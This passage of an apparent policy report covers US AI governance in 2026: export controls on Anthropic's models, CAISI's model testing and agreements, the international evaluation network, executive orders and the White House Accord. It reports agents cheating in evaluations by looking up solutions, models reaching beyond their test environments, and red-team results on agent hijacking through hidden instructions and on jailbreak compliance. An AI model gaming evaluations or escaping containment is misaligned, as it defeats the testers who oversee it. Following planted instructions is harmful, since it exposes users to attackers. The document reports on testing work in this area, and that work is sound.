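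National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The exact legal basis is unclear, but it is most likely the Export Control Reform Act, which provides for letters to a single company. BIS also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, which would explain why the order covered Anthropic's staff. It is debatable whether chatbot use involves an export at all, because users receive the model's answers but not its weights. The order ended after 18 days, before a court could settle the question.

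The government said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that CNN identified the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that this did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Yet LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the company had asked two days earlier for more government oversight, including the power to block models that posed unacceptable risks. Its complaint was therefore more about the evidence and procedure than about the government having that power.

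On 26 June Commerce eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, which let Anthropic offer it to American organisations that *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) calls "trusted". Four days later Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. He wrote that Anthropic had promised to deter and deal with security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. Neither side described the technical changes, so outsiders cannot judge whether the weakness was serious or whether Anthropic fixed it. During the same weeks, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and warned that such oversight should not become permanent.

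### Effects on safety

Selling more American technology and staying ahead of China are different goals from AI safety, which means preventing serious harm regardless of who owns the system. The Exports Program does the least for safety directly. Its packages must include cybersecurity for the models, but the layers Commerce listed in April 2026 do not include tests for dangerous capabilities.

The programme might help indirectly, because an American company that runs its own model can update the safeguards and cut off a user who tries to build a weapon. Nobody can do either once someone has downloaded the weights of a Chinese model such as Kimi K3. The benefit depends on buyers choosing an American service over an open model, and it disappears if the American package itself contains an open model.

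Chip controls make it harder for some companies to train advanced models, but BIS decides who needs a licence mostly by nationality. The new requirement would apply to a Chinese company that used a thousand H100s in Norway to train a harmless weather model, but not to a Norwegian company that used the same machines to train a model to write malware. The controls could still improve safety if they gave American developers enough of a lead to slow down and test their models properly, but they could reduce it if they made Beijing less willing to share information about accidents.

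The customer records that exporters must now collect may be useful for safety. If governments ever agreed to limit large training runs, they would need to know who was using the big data centres, and the records would provide part of that information. BIS gave up a safety measure when it removed the diffusion rule's control on model weights. Developers have commercial reasons to protect their weights, but if a thief used a stolen model for cyberattacks, some of the harm would fall on other people.

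Of these measures, only the order to Anthropic responded to a reported flaw in a model's safeguards. But it fit the problem poorly, because an American criminal could exploit the flaw as easily as a foreign one. It protected the public from both only because Anthropic shut the models down completely. Commerce also acted through a private letter and published no standard for other developers to follow.

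### Partners' worries about dependence

Several governments already feared relying on American AI, and the June suspension made that fear more concrete. Kratsios promises partners that the infrastructure can be locally owned and that sensitive data can stay inside their borders. He told Ratna that, thanks to the National Champions Initiative, "no country has to choose" between a full American system and its own AI industry.

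A country that owns its chips has some protection in a dispute with Washington, because it can keep running them at least until they need replacing. It has no such protection with a closed model that runs on the developer's computers. In Qatar, American companies will operate the data centres that receive up to two thirds of the chips, which leaves much of the new capacity under American management.

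The November rule also gives Singapore grounds to complain of unfairness. Singapore joined Pax Silica as a trusted partner, yet BIS now lists it among the risky destinations. A Singaporean data-centre company needs a licence for advanced chips, while an American competitor in Singapore only has to file monthly reports. The exemption has some logic, since BIS can punish American companies more easily than foreign ones, but honest Singaporean firms lose business as a result. Kratsios had criticised the Biden administration for treating partners in much the same way.

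Foreign governments also face pressure to enforce the American rules. BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond by restricting imports or blacklisting companies. Shortly before, Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

Buying Chinese systems instead of American ones would replace one dependence with another, although models with published weights reduce the problem. A country that wants American technology could bargain for better terms, such as notice before Washington cuts off access and time to move essential services elsewhere. The terms Commerce announced for Qatar include a promise of licences through 2028 and security duties for the buyer, but no such protections.

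## NIST's testing centre and its work with foreign institutes

Two governments can agree on how to measure a model's ability to write malware even if only one of them plans to regulate such models. Much of what remains of American cooperation on AI safety depends on this idea, which has precedents in other fields. The United States signed the Metre Convention in 1875, and NIST still compares its measurements with those of foreign laboratories, although Americans mostly use non-metric units in daily life.

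Shared measurement suits an administration that rejects global governance because it leaves decisions with national governments. Common tests could also save American companies work, as the Biden administration had argued. Even a government that wants no new rules needs to know what a model can do before its agencies rely on it. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI.

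Deciding whether to test a model for racial bias, Chinese propaganda or the ability to escape human control involves a judgement about what matters. Trusted tests also make AI easier to regulate. Because the administration dislikes foreign AI laws, it has a reason to care who designs the tests, and its instructions to the testing centre reflect that concern.

### From AISI to CAISI, clause by clause

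The White House announced the US AI Safety Institute in a fact sheet on 1 November 2023. The Commerce Department replaced the institute's stated duties on 3 June 2025 in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). NIST still uses nearly the same list of tasks, with "SI" in place of "AI".

| Subject | AISI, November 2023 | CAISI, since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Find dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks | Test for national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable" ones |
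| Guidance | Guidelines and benchmarks, partly for regulators writing rules | Guidelines on security, and help for industry with voluntary standards |
| Discrimination, privacy, labelling of AI content | Advise regulators on all three | Not mentioned |
| Companies | One group of outside experts among several | CAISI is their main contact in the government |
| Academia and civil society | Named as partners | Not mentioned |
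| Foreign AI systems | Not mentioned | Assess their abilities, their spread, and any backdoors or malign influence |
| Other governments | Share information and research | Resist "burdensome" regulation of American technology |
| International standards | Not mentioned | Ensure American dominance |

The centre continued to test for dangerous capabilities and to rely on companies' consent. Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation that officials had justified "under the guise of national security", a phrase quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. AISI had no power to regulate anyone, so the charge makes more sense as a complaint about what its guidance might have led to. The Biden administration had expected regulators to use that guidance.

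The word "demonstrable" could matter a great deal, because the centre's leaders can decide whether it covers dangers that have appeared only in experiments. Commerce's examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In his 2024 memorandum, Biden had also told AISI to check whether models could act maliciously on their own or automate the development of other models. Neither ability is in the new list, but the list is introduced with "such as", so CAISI may still test for them.

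The largest addition to CAISI's duties is representing American interests abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A CAISI scientist who advises a foreign institute on testing is therefore also supposed to protect American companies from that country's laws. If the scientist recommends dropping a test, the institute might reasonably wonder whether this is because the test is scientifically weak or because it would be expensive for a company such as Google.

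NIST has always had a commercial purpose. The House Science Committee (2026) quotes the agency's mission as promoting "U.S. innovation and industrial competitiveness" through measurement science, standards and technology. Other countries' institutes serve national interests as well. But Commerce has now written opposition to foreign regulation into the centre's mandate, so the centre's partners can no longer assume that its staff are neutral on such regulation.

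### Leadership, money and legal status

A NIST slide from March 2026 names Andrew Kane as the centre's chief of staff, but Raman was still acting director in November. Collin Burns's departure after four days as director probably made the post harder to fill. Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. Technical experts on frontier models are likely to have worked for a company that makes them, so this objection could rule out many good candidates.

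The chain of command is also unclear. CAISI stayed inside NIST when Commerce renamed it, according to a slide from NIST (2025). But Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that around April 2026 Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce for the decision to move its senior staff closer to the president's advisers.

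Two unnamed former officials gave a looser account in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, saying the White House had asked the centre to report to it informally. Some critics fear that political officials could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others expect the centre to gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to Trump. Both effects are plausible, and greater influence might make interfering with the centre's findings more tempting.

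NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) puts the budget of its testing centre, CAISI, at $11.0 million, slightly more than the $10 million in press reports, and shows a request for $28.0 million for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. NIST gives "global adoption of American AI" and dominance over foreign competitors among its reasons for the increase. The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, even though CAISI borrows expertise from the rest of NIST.

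Even $28 million would be only about a third of what the British institute spends. Representative Obernolte thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Kratsios told him at a House hearing in January that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In April, members of Congress also argued for more funding in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), calling NIST a trusted and impartial leader on technical standards. Funding for testing therefore has support from the White House and Congress, although the press was still reporting the old budget figure in November.

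Congress has not passed any of the bills that would give the centre a permanent legal basis. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, proposed one in 2024, when the centre was still called AISI. A statute could fix its tasks, give its director a term of office or require it to publish results.

### How CAISI tests a model

To test a closed model, CAISI depends on an agreement with the developer, who may supply the model before its release. According to NIST, developers often provide a version with weaker safeguards or none. CAISI can use that version to see what the model can do, even where the finished product may refuse to answer. If the weights are public, CAISI can download them and run the model on its own computers without an agreement.

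The testers then choose tasks. A set of questions may be enough to test basic knowledge of biology or chemistry. Cybersecurity tests often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The testers give the model tools, such as a command line, and limit its attempts. To test an agent's security, they might hide a malicious instruction in an email and see whether the agent follows it while doing a different task for its user.

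CAISI runs the same tasks on other models to determine whether a new model is better at hacking than those already on the market. Experts from other agencies may take part or comment through the TRAINS Taskforce, the government's interagency testing group. The agreements also allow classified tests. The developer receives the findings and can fix any problems before release.

Test results depend heavily on the testers' effort. AISI showed this in January 2025 with an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11 percent of cases, while the testers' best new attack worked in 81 percent. In another experiment, repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent. A low attack success rate may therefore mean either that a model is secure or that the testing was not thorough enough.

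High scores can also be misleading. CAISI has described on its research blog how agents cheat in evaluations, for instance by looking up the solution to a hacking exercise online. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join the University of California, Berkeley, told AP that testers who check only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Reading every step takes much longer, which is hard for CAISI's small staff, who had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

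CAISI's mandate covers unclassified evaluations, while Trump's June 2026 order made the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for the classified test of models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes independent assessors and recommends that NIST publish criteria for the companies that get early access to the models.

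### OpenAI's o1 and the DeepSeek models

In December 2024 AISI and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. They had tested its abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development before its release. On 40 public hacking exercises, AISI found that o1 solved 45 percent, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier model it tested. o1 also solved three cryptography problems that none of the other models could solve. But on a set of tasks in which models try to improve other AI systems, o1 scored 48 percent, one point below the best comparison model.

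The testers called the results preliminary and did not say whether o1 was safe to release. They had little time, and a model may have seen the solutions to public exercises in training. Still, the joint report gave outsiders a fairly precise idea of how much better the new model was at hacking.

CAISI's best-known evaluation is of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In September 2025 it compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI and Opus 4 from Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks in all. CAISI covered ordinary performance, cost, security, political content and how widely people were using the models, and reported that:

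- the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model;
- one American model cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance across 13 benchmarks;
- agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow hidden malicious instructions;
- R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, while the American models complied with 8 percent;
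- the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

The security findings are the most useful, because a company that gives an agent access to its email needs to know how easily a stranger could take over the agent. CAISI tested this in simulated offices, where hijacked agents sent phishing messages and stole passwords. The cost comparison is weaker, because prices change often and CAISI highlighted the American model that came out best. The test of political narratives was lopsided by design, because it could show that Chinese models repeat Beijing's claims but not whether American models repeat Washington's.

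Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware yet still presented the models as a security threat. He has a point about the presentation. CAISI's mandate covers both models that are easy to trick, which may put their users at risk, and models that secretly serve someone else's interests, but readers of the press release could easily confuse the two.

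The comparison was also somewhat uneven. GPT-5 and Opus 4 run on their developers' computers, where the company can add filters, while anyone who downloads DeepSeek's weights has to add their own. This is a real disadvantage of open models, but gpt-oss, whose weights are also public, is a fairer comparison than Opus 4 for judging how well DeepSeek trained its models.

Lutnick used the results to declare that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. His department also promotes American AI to foreign buyers, so it has an interest in what they show. The numbers may still be right, and researchers can repeat much of the work because the weights are public. But the ranking would be easier to trust if it came from an institute with no stake in AI sales. The tested models are also old now, so the figures are weak evidence about current Chinese systems. NIST lists a newer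 assessment, which covers GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

### Agreements with developers

Five developers had testing agreements with CAISI by May 2026.

| Developer | Agreement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024, since renegotiated |
| Anthropic | August 2024, since renegotiated |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 |
| Microsoft | May 2026 |
| xAI | May 2026 |

The centre renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* notes. All five agreements provide for testing models before and after release. The May announcement does not mention Meta, although Tom's Hardware wrote that every major American frontier developer now took part. CAISI did not say what it may publish about a company's model, or what would happen if the company released the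 model before testing was finished.

Anthropic kept its agreement to let the Commerce Department test its models during a dispute with the Pentagon. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and the two sides were still in court in May. Anthropic may have wanted to stay on good terms with the testers, but it had also been calling for more government testing for years.

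### The International Network since 2025

AISI chaired the network, but the administration did not include AISI staff in Vance's delegation to the Paris summit in February 2025. This was the first sign of a smaller American role. AISI's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the same month.

The other members continued, and Singapore led a second joint test of whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Testers tested two open models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The testers asked for help with crimes, for private information and for copyrighted material, and also tried to talk the models out of their safeguards. Both people and AI systems graded the answers.

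The testers found that safeguards varied between languages and types of harm, and that the AI graders did not always agree with the human ones. Literal translation also caused problems, because a request can sound threatening in one language and harmless in another. This work is useful for a country like Kenya, whose citizens might otherwise rely on tests never run in Kiswahili. It also shows why a single American evaluation cannot replace other evaluations.

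In 2025, members tested AI agents in a third exercise. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the part on cybersecurity. The members were more interested in how to test agents than in which model did best, and they concluded that testers need to read an agent's steps as well as its final result. Kapoor made the same point to AP a year later.

The published reports on these two exercises, the largest joint tests after Trump took office, list participants from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. That is every member of the original network except the United States, which has most of the leading developers and had helped lead the first test. The United States apparently did not take part, though CAISI may have contributed informally. CAISI's staff also had other concerns in the first half of 2025, when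 it was unclear whether the institute would survive.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", which the United States and Britain had already removed from the names of their own institutes. NIST's traditional work is measurement, which a government can sponsor without suggesting that it fears AI. The change of name was perhaps necessary to keep the United States in the group.

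If the network's new name was a concession, it was a small one, since the second and third tests had covered safeguards, fraud and hacking under the old name. It would be more serious if members stopped studying risks that Washington considers speculative. The G7 ministers' plan to consult the network's members on risk assessments suggests that the administration still finds the group useful, even if others now do most of the organising.

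The network's weakness is that its joint tests have relied largely on publicly available models. An institute in Nairobi or Canberra has no right to examine an unreleased American model, and CAISI's agreements don't oblige developers to give foreign institutes access. Public models are the easiest to test jointly, but testing them is the least useful because a warning may come too late once a model has been released.

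### Britain and the bilateral agreements

The British AI Security Institute is the main exception, because it has its own agreements with American companies. Microsoft signed one at about the same time as its agreement with CAISI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, said testing helps the company stay ahead of risks such as AI-driven cyberattacks. An American developer can therefore work with both institutes, which can check each other's conclusions.

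In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and a computer on a user's behalf. Each flaw seemed of little use alone, but CAISI's testers combined them with a hijacking attack that worked about half the time. The combination could have let an attacker control the agent's computer remotely and impersonate its user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Meanwhile, the British testers were looking for ways around the company's safeguards against biological misuse. Both institutes also tested the filters Anthropic uses to block requests about dangerous weapons.

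These cases are good evidence that cooperation on testing can work without common rules. Neither government had to regulate OpenAI, and users got a safer product. But the cooperation relied on OpenAI's willingness to invite the testers in and fix what they found. A company that disagreed with the testers about a danger could have released the product anyway.

The technology agreements Trump made in late 2025 give this work official support. In the agreement with Britain, the two governments promised that their institutes would work towards best practices in measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff. The US made similar promises about measurement and standards to Japan and South Korea. These clauses give partners an agreed topic to discuss and a reason to ask for meetings, but they don't give foreign institutes access to models or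 require CAISI to share its findings.

The suspension of the British agreement over trade in December 2025 put these promises in doubt. It probably did less damage to the testing itself, because the two institutes had signed their own memorandum in April 2024, under Biden, and their joint work on o1 needed no larger deal. Scientists who know each other and have permission from the same companies can keep working together during a tariff dispute unless senior officials tell them to stop.

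### Standards bodies and AI agents

A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something, such as formatting a message or documenting a test. Companies adopt most standards voluntarily, but governments often write them into law later. World Trade Organization rules also require members to base their technical regulations on any relevant international standards. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows an official European standard will be presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Cooperation on standards is therefore closer to rule-making than cooperation on measurement is.

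The main international committee on AI standards belongs jointly to the ISO and the IEC, where each country has one vote. A private organisation, the American National Standards Institute, represents the United States and runs the committee's secretariat. NIST sends experts and supplies research but doesn't control the American position, which companies and other members help decide. The State Department leads for the United States in the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose members are governments.

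CAISI has been instructed to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards, an aim that poorly suits committees that work mostly by consensus. Delegates have little reason to accept a proposal just because it is American. The United States has usually done well by sending competent engineers with finished drafts. It could dominate if other countries choose its drafts, but announcing that aim in advance may make them suspicious of even good drafts.

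NIST's main new project is the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which CAISI launched on 17 February 2026, during the New Delhi summit. When someone asks an agent to book a hotel, for example, the hotel's website must identify whose agent it is, check that the person authorised the payment, and limit what the agent can do. If each developer handles this differently, agents from one company may not work with websites built for another company's agents, and criminals will look for weaknesses to exploit.

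Through the initiative, CAISI wants to help industry write standards and promote them abroad, support open protocols that any developer can use, and fund or conduct research on agents' security and identity. NIST asked for comments on security by 9 March and on a paper about agents' identity by 2 April. Companies will write the standards themselves, which is the kind of governance the administration says it prefers. Other countries may adopt the results simply because they want their businesses to be able to work with American agents.

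Large developers will probably have the most influence, since they can afford to send people to meetings for years. A standard for identifying agents would improve safety most if it let investigators trace an agent that caused harm. Some companies and users may resist that because of privacy or cost, and although NIST can raise the issue, it can't impose a solution.

CAISI has other ways of encouraging companies to use its tests. In March 2026 it began working with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, according to ExecutiveGov. If agencies started to prefer products that had passed a CAISI test, companies would have a commercial reason to take the test even though no law required it. CAISI also began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit organisation that develops methods for studying data without revealing it. Such methods could eventually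 let a foreign institute test a model without its developer having to hand it over.

### What has continued since AISI

In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the 2025 change as the continuation of AISI's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risks and public accountability towards speed and competition.

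MacKenzie was largely right about the testing. More developers have agreements than in 2024, and the testers still look at cyberattacks and weapons and still see unreleased models. The worry about agents acting on their own has also returned. In October 2026 the centre, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency published voluntary guidance on handling incidents in which they do so during training or tests, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

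Carvao's concern about accountability looks stronger now than it did in 2025. AISI published a joint report on o1 with numbers for each test, but since AISI became CAISI, the centre's most detailed public evaluations have been of Chinese models. On 30 June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Kratsios and Cairncross to let CAISI resume publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In the *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), he cited the DeepSeek evaluation. He argued that publication helps the United States compete, so people who want regulation are not the only ones asking for it.

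AP reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That cannot be true of the whole period, because the centre's public assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, must date from after the model's release in mid-June. But that assessment does not show how safe American models are. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research group, told AP that decisions of such consequence should be explained in public.

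There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen would be useful to terrorists, and a company may refuse access if it expects rivals to read about its models' weaknesses. CAISI could still publish which models it tested, for which dangers and for how long, and whether the developer fixed the problems. Foreign governments don't get even this information about most American models, so they have to trust the developer, run their own tests after release, or ask the British government.

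## What the White House asks of frontier AI developers

The White House asks frontier AI developers to show the government powerful models early and to check their own work. So far it has preferred voluntary commitments to legal requirements. For example, NIST's testing centre can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. American diplomats offer this approach abroad as an alternative to laws such as the EU's AI Act.

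### The June order on frontier models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He repeated that his administration refuses to stifle AI with burdensome regulation, but added that advanced models introduce "new national security considerations". The main worry was hacking. Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, such as banks and big technology companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic added another 150 organisations on the day Trump signed the order.

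Under the testing scheme described on the White House website, the director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If so, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose some of those partners. The partners then have a chance to repair their own systems before criminals get similar tools. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the scheme.

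The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public might wait much longer. Only a model's hacking ability determines whether the scheme covers it. A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would fall outside the scheme, though NIST's centre could still test that model under its own agreements.

Trump also told Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could share newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs. Homeland Security was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. The attorney general was to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

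Trump ruled out using the order's testing section to require a licence or permit for new models. Some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines, but Tech Policy Press notes that both the final order and a shelved draft from May forbid such a requirement. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The final version also added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

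Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step. OpenAI's Chris Lehane added that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions", possibly a hint that he wanted Congress involved. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release. That overlooks the work of NIST's centre, but the order did bring the NSA and the White House into the process.

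Another law firm, Skadden, advised developers in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. If companies follow this advice, a voluntary review will in practice become a normal part of releasing a model.

Developers also have reason to fear that the government could restrict their foreign sales if they refuse a request for access. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to make Anthropic bar foreigners from its two most advanced models. The ban on mandatory licences did not prevent this, because it limits only what the order's testing section authorises.

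### The order on "super intelligence"

On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents. Older regulations and contracts can stay as they are. According to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the executive branch also "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting". It is unclear how a diplomat would apply that when answering another government's letter about AI.

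Trump had used the new term at the UN General Assembly a week earlier, saying "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". Kratsios used it in the Security Council the next day, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Hindustan Times described the order as an attempt to improve AI's reputation with an American public worried about jobs and electricity prices.

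The order changes the name to "super intelligence" (SI), but for now the term means the same as "artificial intelligence" in an existing statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. A spam filter would probably qualify. When an American official proposes talks on super intelligence, foreign listeners may think of machines smarter than any human, while the official could mean almost any AI under the legal definition.

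A new legal definition of AI would matter more. Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose to Congress a definition that reflects the abilities of today's most advanced systems. If Congress limited the definition to those systems, laws that now apply to all AI might apply to much less of it, depending on which statutes Congress amended.

### The White House Accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day, at a meeting with technology executives. The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

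Microsoft and Amazon's absence from the Accord's signatories is a little surprising. Both made voluntary safety promises to the Biden White House in 2023, as did all the signatories except xAI. Microsoft also has a testing agreement with NIST's centre, so it is evidently willing to work with this administration on safety.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the document. The signatories accept four "layers of controls and audits":

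- **Internal controls.** Each company monitors its models' capabilities and their alignment (how closely their behaviour matches what the developer intended) during training and use. The controls cover cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team.** Its job is to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
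- **An external auditor or evaluator.** This outsider independently assesses whether the controls work.
- **A committee of independent board members.** It oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

The companies also promise to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. The clause about hacking was clearly a response to incidents, disclosed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, in which their own models reached beyond their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

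The four layers resemble how US public companies check their accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires these companies to maintain internal controls over their accounts, and most need an outside auditor to assess those controls. The auditor answers to a committee of independent directors. Unlike the Accord, accounting also has common standards that auditors must follow and a public board that inspects their work and can punish them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord provides neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing. Each company can apparently choose and pay its own auditor.

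Under the Accord, an auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", not whether the model is safe enough to release. If a company set itself a weak control, an auditor could accurately report that it was working as intended. The Accord does not define an unacceptable danger or require anyone to delay a release.

### The dates agreed in December

The Accord first received a timetable on 3 December 2026, when officials met representatives of the six companies. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was among the companies present, according to the White House statement quoted by Reuters (CNA, 2026; The Standard, 2026). The companies made firm promises on three of the layers but stated only an aim on the fourth.

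| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | Promise |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | Promise |
| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 | Promise |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 | Promise |
| Board committee | Meet to review compliance with the Accord | 31 January 2027 | Aim |

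The promises are more modest than they may look. A company can keep the first one by publishing "a roadmap and timeline" for its technical controls, according to a longer quotation in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The White House gave no date for the controls themselves. The promise to hire an auditor also comes with no date for a first audit and no stated duty to publish the results.

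The auditors may begin work up to a month before the minimum standards exist. This could be useful if they help improve the standards, though helping would make them less independent when they later judge a company's performance. The statement also does not specify whether the six companies will share one set of minimum standards or each write their own.

The commitment to hold the board committee's meeting is the weakest, since the companies only "will aim to" do so. Finding independent directors with the right knowledge may take time, and some companies might have to rearrange their boards. But this committee is supposed to make sure problems get fixed, so a long delay would weaken the other layers too.

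Officials and companies used the same meeting to reassure the public about encryption, which protects bank transfers and private messages. They repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". They did not mention any independent check of that assessment.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Reuters said only that members of the administration's "AI task force" had met the companies. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report from iDNES.cz, identifies the task force as Clayton's Super Intelligence Force. The two therefore seem to be the same body, which appears to have taken on following up the Accord.

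In the post creating the Force, which Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* quotes at length, Trump presented it as a sequel to the "Historic" Accord. The Force is to coordinate federal work so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and to protect the interests of all Americans. It is also to coordinate the government's contacts with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, a list that does not include foreign governments.

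The Force must report on AI's risks and opportunities and the role the federal government should play. Its 120 days end around 1 February 2027, just after the Accord's last deadline, so Clayton should know by then which companies have kept their promises. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the Force will also review how companies report AI-related hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers.

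Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the White House is not presenting the Force as a regulator. It can ask a company for an audit report, but it would need another agency's powers to demand one. Clayton has no technology industry background, but he knows a lot about auditing and disclosure from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees companies' financial reporting, during Trump's first term. The commission brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions in those years, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

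On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. He named no members, and it is unclear whether the Force has replaced that idea.

### Why the administration prefers promises to a law

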